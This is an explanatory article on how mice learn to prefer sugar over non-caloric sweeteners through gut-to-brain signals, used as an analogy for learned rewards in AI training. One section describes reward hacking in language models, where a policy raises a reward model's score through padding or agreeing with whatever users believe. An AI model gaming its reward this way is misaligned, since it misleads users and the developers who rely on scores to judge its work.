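# How animals correct reward signals that stop tracking nutrition, and what this suggests for learned rewards in AI

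## Reward signals as stand-ins for what they track

A reward signal is a quantity that strengthens the behaviour leading up to it. In animals it is nerve activity, and food is its most familiar source. In machine learning it is a number that training is designed to increase. Both usually stand in for something harder to measure. Animals need nutrition, and a sweet taste is an early sign that it is coming. A company training a chatbot wants helpful and honest answers, and a second model's score is a quick estimate of whether an answer is both. These signals can be wrong, and animals have some means of noticing when they are.

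Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, gave mice one bottle of glucose solution and one of acesulfame K, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. The mice first drank from both bottles at similar rates, but by 48 hours they drank almost only the glucose. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, found that mice also come to prefer table sugar to the sweetener sucralose.

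Nutrition is the *target* here, what the reward signal ought to promote. Sweetness is the *proxy*, a measurable signal that the animal uses in the target's place. A *non-caloric sweetener* such as sucralose causes *decoupling*, meaning that the proxy no longer rises and falls with the target. The mouse can correct for this using a *nutrient signal*, which is information about swallowed food that reaches the brain from the gut or from later metabolism. This serves as a *checking signal*, a second measurement that changes how much the animal trusts the first. *Recalibration* is a lasting change in the taste's value that results from this check. A checking signal has to be closer to the target than the proxy is, but it is still only a measurement and can also be wrong.

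### Why an animal needs a proxy at all

Animals can't rely on nutrition itself as the reward for swallowing, because they have to decide whether to swallow before they have any evidence of what the food will supply. When Buchanan and colleagues ran sugar straight into the small intestine of anaesthetised mice, the vagus nerve, which connects gut and brain, responded within seconds. But swallowed food has to pass through the stomach first, and digestion and metabolism take longer still, so the animal takes many more mouthfuls in the meantime.

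Timing is one case of a wider problem. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that proxies are almost unavoidable in any complex system that pursues a goal, because the system can observe only some things, cannot foresee every circumstance, and must choose. To choose consistently, it must rank its options on a single scale. Sweetness works well as such a scale because an animal can taste it immediately and it comes in degrees.

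### What the sweet receptor responds to

Sweet taste depends mainly on one receptor, a pair of proteins (T1R2 and T1R3) in the membrane of certain taste cells. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* (Cornut, Belloir and colleagues, 2026) describes how cultured cells made to produce this pair respond to every compound people perceive as sweet, including sugars, synthetic sweeteners and a few plant proteins. Mice that lack either protein lose their sensitivity to artificial sweeteners but keep some response to glucose-containing sugars. Cats have a non-functional gene for T1R2 and show no preference for carbohydrates.

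The outer part of T1R2 has two lobes that hinge like a clamshell. In *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy on frozen samples to compare the receptor with and without a sweetener. Sucralose, a chlorinated relative of table sugar, sits between the lobes and narrows the opening from 112 degrees to 103. A loop of T1R2 then pushes into the boundary with T1R3, and the lower lobes of the two proteins move apart, which the team thinks activates the receptor. Advantame, a sweetener with a different chemical structure, closes the lobes to the same angle. When the receptor is activated, calcium levels rise inside the taste cell, an ion channel opens, and the cell releases ATP, a small molecule that stimulates the taste nerve.

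Researchers still disagree about whether T1R3 also binds sweeteners. The recent structures show binding only in T1R2, but earlier experiments found that both proteins bind sucrose, glucose and sucralose. Either way, no step in the sequence measures energy. The receptor responds to how a molecule fits, and sucralose fits well enough to taste about 600 times as sweet as table sugar.

Animals don't have to learn to like sweetness. In *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that human fetuses already prefer sweet compounds in the amniotic fluid. This *innate sweet liking* differs from *flavour-nutrient learning*, in which an animal comes to prefer a flavour because nutrients followed it. Tan and colleagues separated the two in mice by silencing the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar in the gut. The mice still chose sweet solutions over water but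 never developed a preference for sugar over sweetener.

Sweetness is a less reliable guide to sugar content in ultra-processed foods than in unprocessed ones. Teo, Tso and colleagues (2021), in *Taste of Modern Diets*, compared a trained panel's sweetness ratings with the sugar content of 263 foods eaten in Singapore. The correlation was 0.72 among unprocessed foods and 0.42 among ultra-processed ones. The squares of these correlations show that sweetness accounts for about half the variation in sugar in the first group and less than a fifth in the second. Some foods were assigned the ratings of similar foods (blueberries took their score from strawberries), so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The link between saltiness and sodium, however, was stronger in ultra-processed foods. Sugar is also only part of nutrition, and earlier surveys that Teo and colleagues review found that sweetness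 did not track total energy in American, Australian or Malaysian diets.

### Reward, learned value and prediction error

To see how a checking signal could change the value of a taste, it helps to separate reward from *learned value*. Reward is what arrives now. Learned value is a stored estimate of how much reward a cue or an action leads to, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. The *reward prediction error* is the difference between what arrived and what the animal expected. If a flavour has led a mouse to expect 5 units of reward and it receives 2, then

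error = 2 − 5 = −3.

A simple learning rule moves the stored value a fraction of the way towards the new evidence. If the fraction is one tenth, the flavour's value falls from 5 to 4.7, and more disappointments lower it further. Psychologists call the resulting loss of a learned response "extinction".

Neuroscientists associate this error with dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain neurons release. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea to recordings from macaques that Schultz, Dayan and Montague interpreted in the 1990s. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more when an unexpected reward came, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and did not change their firing when a reward came as predicted. Later work showed that the signal can cause learning. If a rat has learned that one cue reliably predicts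 food, it normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because it already expects the food. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in that situation, the rats did learn about the second cue.

The simple account is only partly right. Many dopamine neurons do not show the pattern it describes, depending on where in the brain they project. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting neutral cues with no reward attached. So a change in dopamine does not by itself prove that an animal has revised the value of a food.

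A prediction error can correct an estimate only against what the system counts as reward. If sweetness is the only reward, a mouse that expects a sweet mouthful and gets one has a prediction error of zero, however little nourishment follows. Learning will then make the mouse very good at predicting sweetness, but the taste will lose value only if the nutrient signal also counts toward the reward.

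### When pressure on a proxy makes it fail

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats and later, to avoid heaps of corpses, for rat tails. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the money. John and colleagues use the episode to define four roles, including the "goal", which is the target, and then apply them to a wide range of cases, including diet.

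| Role | Definition | Hanoi | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The part of the system that pursues a goal by giving feedback | Colonial government | The organism |
| Goal | The state the regulator seeks | Fewer rats | Nutrition and health |
| Agent | Whatever the feedback rewards or selects | Rat catchers | Representations of foods in the brain |
| Proxy | The output the regulator uses to approximate the goal | Corpses, then tails | Reward from sweetness or saltiness |

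The agents in the diet column are the brain's competing representations of different foods, rather than the mouse. A representation gains strength when its food delivers reward. John and colleagues say explicitly that a proxy can fail through selection or reinforcement alone, without anyone intentionally gaming it.

They propose that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. First, the regulator's feedback must depend on the proxy and affect the agents, so that something in the system pushes the proxy upward. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain routes to the proxy that at least partly bypass the goal. Breeding rats was one such route, and sucralose is another. They also suggest that more complex systems offer more of these routes, but say this idea still needs rigorous testing.

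Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies are hard to fake because they are causally tied to the goal, and some systems tolerate considerable divergence between proxy and goal. John and colleagues also expect less divergence when the regulator is itself under selection, as an animal is, because an animal that chose food by the wrong signal for long enough would leave few descendants.

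The mouse encountered a sweet substance with no nutritional value because an experimenter put it in the cage, whereas the rat catchers in Hanoi found their loophole themselves because the bounty paid them to. A check that works when outside events occasionally separate a reward signal from what it tracks may do much worse against a search that steers toward cases where the two are separated.

### Reward models and reward hacking

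Training a language model by reinforcement requires a reward for far more outputs than people can read. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a second model to supply the reward. The model being trained is the *policy*, the rule that chooses outputs. The second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict human or other judgements, and its scores are then used to train the policy.

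According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), Christiano and colleagues pioneered the method in 2017 on Atari games and robotic tasks, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022. Developers usually start by training the policy on demonstrations of good answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark which of the two they prefer. The reward model learns to give scores that reproduce those choices. For answers A and B, the usual formula, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is

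P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a high score on its own does not mean that an answer is good. In the last stage an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

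In John and colleagues' terms, the developer's intent is the goal, the score is the proxy, and the training process rewards some ways of answering over others. Both of their conditions hold. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward without advancing the target, or while harming it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padding answers and agreeing with whatever the user believes among the common forms. It defines the proxy gap as an output's true value minus its proxy score. Early in training, high scores tend to go with good answers, but stronger optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores become unreliable.

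Wang and colleagues start from the fact that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. The sweet receptor has a similar weakness, since both sugar and sucralose activate it. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising such a compressed reward. John and colleagues make a weaker claim, in which constraints can hold the pressure back, and this seems a safer starting point. For instance, developers can collect fresh human judgements on the updated policy's answers and retrain the reward model, which gives them a kind of checking signal.

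### Full, no longer in need, or corrected

A mouse may drink less of something for several reasons, and only one of them is a correction of the proxy.

An animal that eats less of a food may simply be full. When Buchanan and colleagues delivered a fat solution into the stomachs of mice, the mice ate less of their ordinary chow, though they had learned nothing new about it. The effect disappeared when the team used light to silence a class of sensor cells in the gut lining.

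The animal's needs may also have changed. Metabolic state affects how attractive sugar is, and von Molitor and colleagues describe hormones, including leptin, that alter how taste cells respond to sweetness. A food can lose its appeal when the body has enough of what it supplies and regain it when the shortage returns, even though its taste remains an accurate guide to its nutrition throughout.

The remaining possibility is that the mouse has learned the taste was misleading. Such a change should persist when the mouse is hungry again and should depend on what the mouse experienced after the taste.

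Measuring total intake alongside choice helps to show whether fullness explains a change in preference. Mice that had learned to prefer table sugar to sucralose took only 59% of their drink from the sugar bottle when light silenced the same gut cells, against 91% for ordinary littermates under the same light. Silencing the cells did not change how much the mice drank in total, so fullness cannot explain the weaker preference. The preference returned in later tests without the light, so silencing had blocked information without erasing what the mice had learned.

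The length of a test matters too. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* contrasts brief licking tests, which capture the response to taste itself, with 48-hour bottle tests, which give animals time to connect a taste with its consequences. Even a long two-bottle test measures only relative preference. A mouse that ends up preferring sugar may have learned to value the sweetener less, or only to value the sugar more.

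## How the gut tells sugar from sweetener

Mice that cannot taste sweetness can still learn to prefer sugar, so some of the information that distinguishes sugar from sweetener must reach the brain by a route other than the tongue. Neuroscientists have traced one such route from the small intestine through the vagus nerve to the brainstem. They agree on most of its parts but not on what it measures.

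### Learning to prefer sugar without tasting it

Sweet taste depends on an ion channel in taste cells called TRPM5. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling* (2008), de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues studied mice that lack this channel. At first the mice showed no preference between water and a solution of table sugar (sucrose). According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, the researchers then alternated between giving them water and sucrose for six days. Each liquid had its own side of the cage. In a final test, both bottles held water, and the mice drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been, according to Scitizen's news report on the experiment, *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008). Since the bottles held the same liquid, the mice must have learned which side to choose from what happened after they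 had swallowed the sucrose.

When the training was repeated with sucralose, normal mice drank it readily, but mice without TRPM5, which cannot taste sweetness, ignored it and developed no preference for its side. Sucrose also raised dopamine in the brains of the mice without TRPM5, while sucralose did not.

The mice had gone without food and water before the experiments, which may have affected how rewarding they found calories, according to Scientific American. Tan and colleagues later avoided this problem by using mice that had free access to food and were not short of water. Two sweet-blind strains, one lacking TRPM5 and the other lacking both proteins of the sweet receptor, still switched to sugar when the alternative was acesulfame K.

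De Araujo and colleagues attributed the preference solely to calories, but comparing sucrose with sucralose cannot establish this, because sucrose both supplies energy and releases glucose in the gut, while sucralose does neither. Comparing different sugars helps to separate the two explanations. In *Flavor preference conditioning by different sugars in sweet ageusic Trpm5 knockout mice*, Sclafani and Ackroff (2015) report that mice without TRPM5 strongly prefer glucose in 24-hour tests, mildly prefer galactose, and show no preference for fructose. All three sugars supply energy, so the mice must be learning from something more specific than calories.

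### Into the gut lining

Sucrose is a glucose molecule joined to a fructose molecule. Enzymes in the small intestine split them, and each enters the cells of the gut lining through a different protein. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, explain that glucose enters almost exclusively through SGLT1 (sodium-glucose transporter 1), which sits in the membrane facing the contents of the gut. Fructose uses another transporter, GLUT5.

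SGLT1 moves glucose into a cell together with sodium ions. The ions are positively charged, so their entry changes the voltage across the cell's membrane. In a cell that can release chemical signals, this change can trigger their release before the cell has burned any of the glucose.

Researchers can test this idea with MDG (α-methyl-D-glucopyranoside), a glucose molecule with a small chemical group attached. SGLT1 carries MDG into the cell, but the body cannot use it for energy. Tan and colleagues found 168 vagal neurons that responded to MDG in the intestine, and 159 of them also responded to glucose. Phlorizin, a drug that blocks SGLT1, greatly reduced the neurons' responses to glucose.

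Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, produced mice with no working SGLT1. None of the 903 vagal neurons they imaged in these mice responded to sugar in the gut, though 174 responded to fat. The team had to raise the mice on a fructose-based diet because, as Berthoud and colleagues note, mice without SGLT1 cannot absorb the glucose in standard starch-based food and die within two days of weaning if they eat it.

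In the gut, sucralose acts on T1R3, one half of the tongue's sweet receptor, which some cells in the gut lining also carry. The response does not depend on the transporter SGLT1. When Buchanan and colleagues blocked SGLT1, the vagus nerve responded to sucralose as before. The receptor's other half, T1R2, was almost absent from the gut cells they examined, so T1R3 may detect sweeteners there on its own. Gurmarin, which blocks sweet receptors in rodents, abolished the nerve's response to sucralose but left its response to sucrose intact. So although sucrose activates the sweet receptor on the tongue, it does not appear to act through it in the gut.

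### Neuropod cells

Most cells in the gut lining absorb nutrients. Fewer than one in a hundred are enteroendocrine cells, which release hormones in response to the gut's contents. Some of these, called neuropod cells, also connect to the vagus nerve through synapses, where they pass chemical signals, or transmitters, directly to the nerve. Buchanan and colleagues studied neuropod cells in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, that make the hormone cholecystokinin (CCK).

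The vagal neurons seem to need these cells to detect sugar. When the team grew vagal neurons alone in a dish and applied sugars and sucralose, 58 of 59 did not respond, but neurons that had connected with neuropod cells in the dish did respond. When the team used light to silence the neuropod cells in living mice, the vagus nerve stopped responding to sucrose, MDG and sucralose. The same population of cells therefore passes on both sugar and sweetener signals.

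Individual neuropod cells differ in what they detect. Of 26 that responded to glucose or sucralose, 14 responded only to glucose, four only to sucralose and eight to both. Sugar entering through SGLT1 makes the cells release glutamate, a common transmitter in the brain, while sucralose makes them release ATP, which taste cells on the tongue also use. Drugs that block glutamate receptors eliminated the vagal response to MDG and reduced the early part of the response to sucrose, but did not affect the response to sucralose. A drug that blocks ATP receptors had the opposite pattern of effects. Small cultures of gut tissue from mice and from one human donor also released glutamate in response to sucrose and MDG, but not to sucralose.

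To test whether the glutamate signal affects choice, the team put a small dose of the blocking drugs into the duodenum of four mice that had learned to prefer sucrose. Their preference for sucrose over sucralose fell from 82% to 44%. The same dose had no effect when given to the whole body, so the drugs were probably acting in the gut. The team also stimulated the neuropod cells with light whenever mice drank sucralose, and the mice drank more of it. Blocking glutamate prevented the increase.

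Li and colleagues disagree that glutamate carries the sugar signal. They used the same two glutamate blockers while imaging vagal neurons and saw no change in the response to sugar, but a drug that blocks the CCK receptor eliminated nearly all of it. Buchanan and colleagues had also tried that drug, at half the dose. In their recordings, it weakened the response to sucrose only after the first two minutes, and it did not change the mice's preference.

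Anatomy gives some support to the idea that a hormone carries the sugar signal. *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* (Iba, Kitano and Iwasaki, 2025) describes direct contacts between neuropod cells and the vagus as relatively infrequent. Most of the nerve endings it describes lie close to hormone-releasing cells without forming a synapse, where a hormone could reach them at high concentration. But CCK is best known for making animals stop eating, so it is an odd candidate for a signal that makes them want more. Li and colleagues attribute this effect to a distinct group of vagal neurons that respond to CCK. When they silenced that group, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar.

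The conflict between the recordings remains unexplained. The two teams used different stimuli and methods. Buchanan and colleagues also tested mice that already preferred sugar, while Li and colleagues watched the preference develop. Glutamate may matter more at one of these stages and CCK at the other, though Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier work in which blocking CCK did not stop animals learning to prefer sugar. Both teams agree that the signal starts with SGLT1.

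### The vagus nerve and the brainstem

Between 75% and 90% of the fibres in the vagus nerve carry signals from the organs to the brain. Their cell bodies lie in two clusters in the neck, the nodose ganglia. Tan and colleagues exposed these clusters in anaesthetised mice and used a fluorescent protein to track the activity of individual neurons while solutions passed through the intestine. A ten-second pulse of glucose activated 205 of 4,803 neurons, or about 4%.

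The pulse was kept short as a precaution, because concentrated solutions draw water out of cells and some vagal neurons respond to this whatever the solution contains. An earlier study had identified some neurons as possible nutrient sensors, but they turned out to respond to concentrated salt as well as concentrated glucose. Tan and colleagues found that these neurons were not needed for a sugar preference to develop.

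The evidence on sweeteners is less consistent. Of roughly 200 neurons that responded to a longer pulse of glucose, fewer than 1% also responded to acesulfame K. But acesulfame K, saccharin and sucralose all increased electrical activity when Buchanan and colleagues recorded from the whole nerve. Part of the difference may come from which neurons each team counted. Of the 54 neurons that Buchanan and colleagues imaged individually, 41% responded only to sucrose and 22% only to sucralose. A sweetener could therefore activate the nerve without activating the neurons that respond to glucose. The signal that sweeteners send from the gut does not teach mice to prefer them.

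The signal next reaches the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem region that receives information from the internal organs. Tan and colleagues found that drinking glucose or MDG activated many neurons there, while acesulfame K had no significant effect compared with water. Glucose delivered into the stomach activated them as well as glucose the mice drank, and the response to sugar in the gut disappeared after the team cut both vagus nerves.

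To show that mice need these brainstem neurons to learn a preference for sugar, researchers had to silence them without silencing their neighbours. They used mice in which a drug switches on a gene only in neurons that are active when it is given. The mice drank glucose and received the drug, which tagged the active neurons. A virus then supplied the tagged neurons with part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a neuron from passing on signals. These mice kept their innate liking for sweetness but learned no preference for sugar, so the innate liking and the learned preference must rely on at least partly separate neurons.

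Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) found in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* that glucose in the intestine also quickly activates the frontal cortex, and that this too depends on SGLT1 and the vagus.

Some older experiments do not fit this account. In several studies reviewed by Berthoud and colleagues, animals still learned to prefer flavours that came with glucose after surgeons cut the vagus below the diaphragm. This surgery destroys many kinds of fibre at once, and Berthoud and colleagues suggest that the nervous system may have adapted afterwards, or that some relevant fibres may have survived or grown back. Another route may also be able to carry enough information for learning when the vagus is missing. None of the reviewed studies checked whether glucose still activated the brainstem after the surgery, which would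 help to decide between these explanations. Tan and colleagues prevented the preference by silencing the vagal neurons genetically, but only half of the animals survived that procedure.

### Transport or metabolism?

Tan and colleagues argue that the system detects the sugar molecule itself, since mice came to prefer MDG to acesulfame K although neither supplies energy. On this view, the signal depends on transport through SGLT1, not on what the body later does with the sugar.

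*Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2018) tested MDG against glucose instead. Hungry mice licked a spout containing one of two flavours, both sweetened with sucralose. Each lick could trigger a small infusion into the stomach, of glucose for one flavour and MDG for the other. The flavours alternated over eight daily sessions. The mice then chose between the two flavours for five minutes without any infusions, so the test measured what they had learned. The share of licks for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 43% before training to 92% afterwards. With more dilute infusions it rose from 41% to 67%, and in a control group that received only water it stayed at 46%.

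Six mice strongly preferred glucose to MDG, which suggests that transport is not all that matters. Both substances enter through SGLT1, and at these concentrations both teach mice to prefer a flavour when the alternative is water. But MDG may have drawbacks of its own. The body cannot break it down, and Berthoud and colleagues suggest that it may accumulate and produce signals that suppress learning. Zhang and colleagues saw clear signs of gut discomfort in mice given stronger MDG solutions, though they used weaker ones in the experiment.

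To bypass the gut, researchers also infused glucose into the portal vein, which carries blood from the intestine to the liver. This raised dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, but infusing MDG did not. The difference suggests a signal that arises after absorption, though dopamine is only indirect evidence of learning.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret. Surgery that rerouted food past the duodenum did not weaken the preference for glucose over MDG, which was 82% in these mice and 80% after a sham operation. They take this as evidence that glucose is sensed after absorption. But the surgery left most of the small intestine in use, and Berthoud and colleagues report that in rats, infusing glucose into the jejunum, the next stretch of intestine, is enough to teach a preference. The result shows that mice can learn without the duodenum,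 but not whether they need transport to do so.

Tellez, Ren and colleagues (2013), in *Glucose utilization rates regulate intake levels of artificial sweeteners*, found that disrupting the body's use of glucose lastingly reduced how much sweetener mice drank and suppressed dopamine release while they drank sugar. Hungry mice shifted from sweetener towards glucose once they had experienced glucose while hungry. The Physiological Society, announcing the study, added that hungry mice were more likely to switch completely to sugar, even when the sweetener was much sweeter. These findings suggest that metabolism matters, though depriving cells of fuel probably affects more than one signal.

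Mice without the SGLT1 transporter do not learn from glucose infusions, but they also absorb little glucose, so the knockout cannot show whether the signal comes from transport or from later metabolism. Buchanan and colleagues' experiment is more informative because the mice continued to absorb glucose normally. Silencing their neuropod cells still weakened their preference for sucrose, so absorbed glucose could not make up for the missing gut signal, at least in the short term. The test lasted an hour and used mice that had already learned, so it is weaker evidence of how metabolism contributes to learning over several days.

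The behavioural results are easier to reconcile than the rival interpretations suggest. Tan and colleagues found that mice preferred MDG to a sweetener, and Zhang and colleagues found that they preferred glucose to MDG. Both results would be expected if transport has some value to the mouse and metabolism adds to that value.

How transport and metabolism combine is less clear, but their effects cannot simply add. If transport contributed 2 units of value and metabolism 3, to use invented numbers, glucose would be worth 5, MDG 2 and a sweetener 0. Fructose, which supplies energy without using SGLT1, would be worth 3, so mice should easily learn to prefer it to a sweetener. But mice of the common laboratory strain that both teams used do not learn to prefer fructose to acesulfame K.

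A better guess is that metabolism strengthens the transport signal without having much effect alone:

value = T × (1 + M),

where T is the effect of transport and M the boost from metabolism. With T = 2 and M = 1.5, glucose is again worth 5 and MDG 2, but fructose is worth 0 because its T is 0. Experiments in rats offer some support for this. Infusions of glucose into the portal vein did not teach rats to prefer a flavour mixed with saccharin, but did teach them to prefer one mixed with glucose. Berthoud and colleagues conclude that glucose in the portal vein is effective when the gut is also sensing nutrients. They add that portal glucose alone can teach rats to prefer a particular drinking spout, so the rule is not absolute. It is also possible that the metabolic signal depends on burning glucose in particular, which would explain the failure of fructose without any multiplication.

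Galactose and a glucose analogue called 3-OMG complicate both versions. They enter cells through SGLT1 and activate the same vagal neurons as glucose, but they are much less effective at creating preferences.

| Substance | Supplies usable energy | Enters through SGLT1 | Learned preference in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| MDG | No | Yes | Present, but weaker than for glucose |
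| Galactose | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| 3-OMG | No | Yes | Weak |
| Fructose | Yes | No | None in the common laboratory strain |
| Sucralose | Almost none | No | None from its effects in the gut |

Berthoud and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Glucose and MDG also activate a related sensor, SGLT3, but galactose and 3-OMG do not, so learning may require both sensors. Alternatively, galactose and 3-OMG may have effects after absorption that interfere with learning. In either case, the activity of these vagal neurons does not fully predict what a mouse will learn to prefer.

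### The checking signal is also a proxy

The SGLT1 signal tracks nutrition more closely than sweetness does, because it begins only when sugar is entering the body, but it doesn't measure energy. Fructose supplies about as much energy as glucose but barely affects the signal, so when a mouse drinks table sugar, the signal comes almost entirely from the glucose half. MDG activates the signal in the intestine without supplying energy, much as sucralose activates sweet taste on the tongue.

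Tan and colleagues showed that a false sugar signal can reverse which of two drinks mice prefer. They gave mice a choice between cherry and grape drinks, both artificially sweetened, one more than the other. The mice took 18% of their drink from the less sweet flavour. The team then added to that flavour a drug that, in these mice, switched on the sugar-responsive neurons in the brainstem. After 48 hours the mice took 61% from it, although it was still less sweet and had no more nutritional value than before. Mice whose neurons did not respond to the drug barely changed, going from 19% to 21%. Whatever other evidence the first group had about the drink did not prevent the error in that time.

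Tan and colleagues suggest that chemists might one day make sweeteners that activate both the tongue's receptor and the gut's sugar pathway, and that these could help people eat less sugar. That may be good for public health, but neither sweet taste nor the gut signal that checks it would then reliably indicate energy. The results with MDG suggest that a mouse might be satisfied with such a sweetener if the only alternative were an ordinary one, but would still learn to prefer glucose if it had the chance.

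These weaknesses matter less in ordinary food, because the fructose in fruit and table sugar comes with glucose, and animals do not normally encounter MDG. The gut signal is useful because its errors differ from those of taste. Sucralose activates the tongue's sweet receptor but cannot enter gut cells through SGLT1, so a mouse that uses both signals can learn to tell it from sugar. Some gut cells also carry part of the sweet receptor, and sucralose activates it there too, so learning from that signal would repeat the tongue's error. But mice without T1R3, a part of the receptor, still learn from sugar in the gut, and infusions of sucralose into the stomach teach mice no preference.

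### Fat and other nutrients

Animals also learn to prefer fat in this way. Li and colleagues gave mice a choice between a fat emulsion and acesulfame K. The mice preferred the sweetener at first, but by 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They also came to prefer fat to a sugar solution with the same number of calories, which is further evidence that the gut responds to more than calories. Mice that lack TRPM5 cannot taste fat, but they learned to prefer it too.

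Fat activates two receptors in the gut, GPR40 and GPR120. Mice that lacked only one of them still developed a preference for fat. Mice that lacked both were attracted to fat at first but did not develop a preference for it. They still learned to prefer sugar as usual, so the loss was specific to fat.

The sugar and fat signals partly converge in the vagus nerve. Among 1,813 neurons, 151 responded to both sugar and fat, and 153 responded only to fat. The shared neurons also responded to amino acids, the building blocks of protein. Silencing the shared neurons prevented mice from learning to prefer either sugar or fat. Silencing the fat-only neurons prevented them from learning to prefer fat but left sugar learning intact, so learning to prefer fat requires both groups.

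The shared pathway efficiently combines several measurements into one signal. That signal can make a food more attractive, but it doesn't identify which nutrient the food contained, so an animal would need other information to tell a shortage of protein from a shortage of sugar.

Insects can also detect the value of sugar without tasting it. In 2011 Dus and colleagues reported that starved fruit flies with mutations in their sugar taste receptors still chose to eat sugar over plain jelly. The flies also chose ordinary glucose over its mirror-image form, which they cannot use for energy. In that comparison the flies chose the sugar that gave them energy, whereas mice that choose MDG over acesulfame K get no energy from either.

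## How a nutrient signal changes the value of a taste

A sugar signal from the gut carries no information about which food produced it. To influence the next meal, it has to change the stored value of something the animal can recognise without swallowing, usually a flavour. Flavour includes smell as well as taste, so two equally sweet drinks can still be easy to tell apart.

### Two flavours and a stomach tube

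The standard experiment on flavour-nutrient learning pairs each of two flavours with a different infusion into the stomach, as Zhang and colleagues did to compare glucose with MDG. In the preprint *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) used grape and lemon-lime drinks, both sweetened with saccharin. Over six days of training, licks for one flavour triggered infusions of glucose and licks for the other triggered infusions of water. Hungry mice chose between the two flavours for an hour before training and again after it, and the share of their licks that went to the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35% to 81%.

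Innate liking for sweetness cannot explain the shift, because both drinks contained the same amount of saccharin and the infused glucose never touched the tongue. The team also varied which flavour came with glucose, so that a general preference for grape would not be mistaken for learning. Hunger probably helped, since *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* reports that this kind of learning became stronger when a group of hunger-promoting neurons stayed active during training.

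An hour-long choice test shows that a preference has changed, but a much shorter test better shows whether the animal responds differently to the taste itself. Myers, Summers and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Post-Ingestive Feedback in the Development of an Enhanced Appetite*, used rats' ability to taste a slight difference between glucose and fructose, although both activate the sweet receptor. In their second experiment, two groups of rats drank each sugar in separate sessions while a pump delivered sugar to the stomach. One group received the same sugar in the stomach as in the mouth. The other received the opposite sugar, so the stomach ended up with a mixture whichever sugar the rat drank. A third group never tasted either sugar and drank a corn oil emulsion during the infusions.

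Afterwards the rats were offered each sugar for 15 seconds at a time, without infusions. The matched group licked more for glucose than for fructose at the two lower of three concentrations, while the other two groups tended to lick more for fructose. So neither tasting both sugars nor receiving both in the gut was enough to make glucose more attractive. The rats had to experience each taste together with its own consequences. In half-hour tests, however, all three groups licked more for glucose, so the learned response to the taste was only one influence on how much they drank.

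These results show that mice can learn to value two sweet tastes differently even when the tastes are hard to tell apart. A mouse that loses interest in sucralose may have learned about sucralose in particular, without changing how much it values sweetness in general.

### Dopamine in the midbrain and the amygdala

The dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, are an obvious candidate for connecting flavours with nutrients because dopamine is linked to prediction errors. Grove and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that silences these neurons and kept the light on throughout training. These mice took 48% of their licks from the glucose-paired flavour before training and 53% after. Control mice went from 35% to 81%. Their lower starting point gave them more room to rise, but it can't account for a gain of 46 percentage points against 5.

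With the neurons silenced, mice drank as much as usual of Ensure, a liquid food whose calories they already knew, but drank less of a new flavour on the first day it came with glucose infusions. The neurons therefore seem to matter when a food supplies more than the animal expected, as a prediction error would require. The team did not silence them in the opposite case, when a familiar flavour loses its nutrients and so supplies less than expected, as sucralose does.

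*Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that individual dopamine neurons in this region respond to nutrients or water at particular stages of ingestion. In the newer work, only 11% of the region's dopamine neurons became active when nutrients entered the stomach. To find where these neurons release dopamine, the team used a fluorescent protein that brightens when dopamine binds to it. Infusing Ensure into the stomach raised the signal by 18% in part of the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning what cues predict. The rise began about 48 seconds after nutrients entered the stomach and lasted about nine minutes after the infusion ended. Glucose had a similar effect, and water had none.

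The front of the basolateral amygdala responded about three times as strongly as the back, which responded more to injections that make mice ill. The dopamine release depended on the same gut sensors as the learned preference. A drug that blocks SGLT1 prevented the response to glucose, and fructose caused no response. Galactose is an exception here, as in the vagus nerve, because it caused strong dopamine release although mice learn only a weak preference from it.

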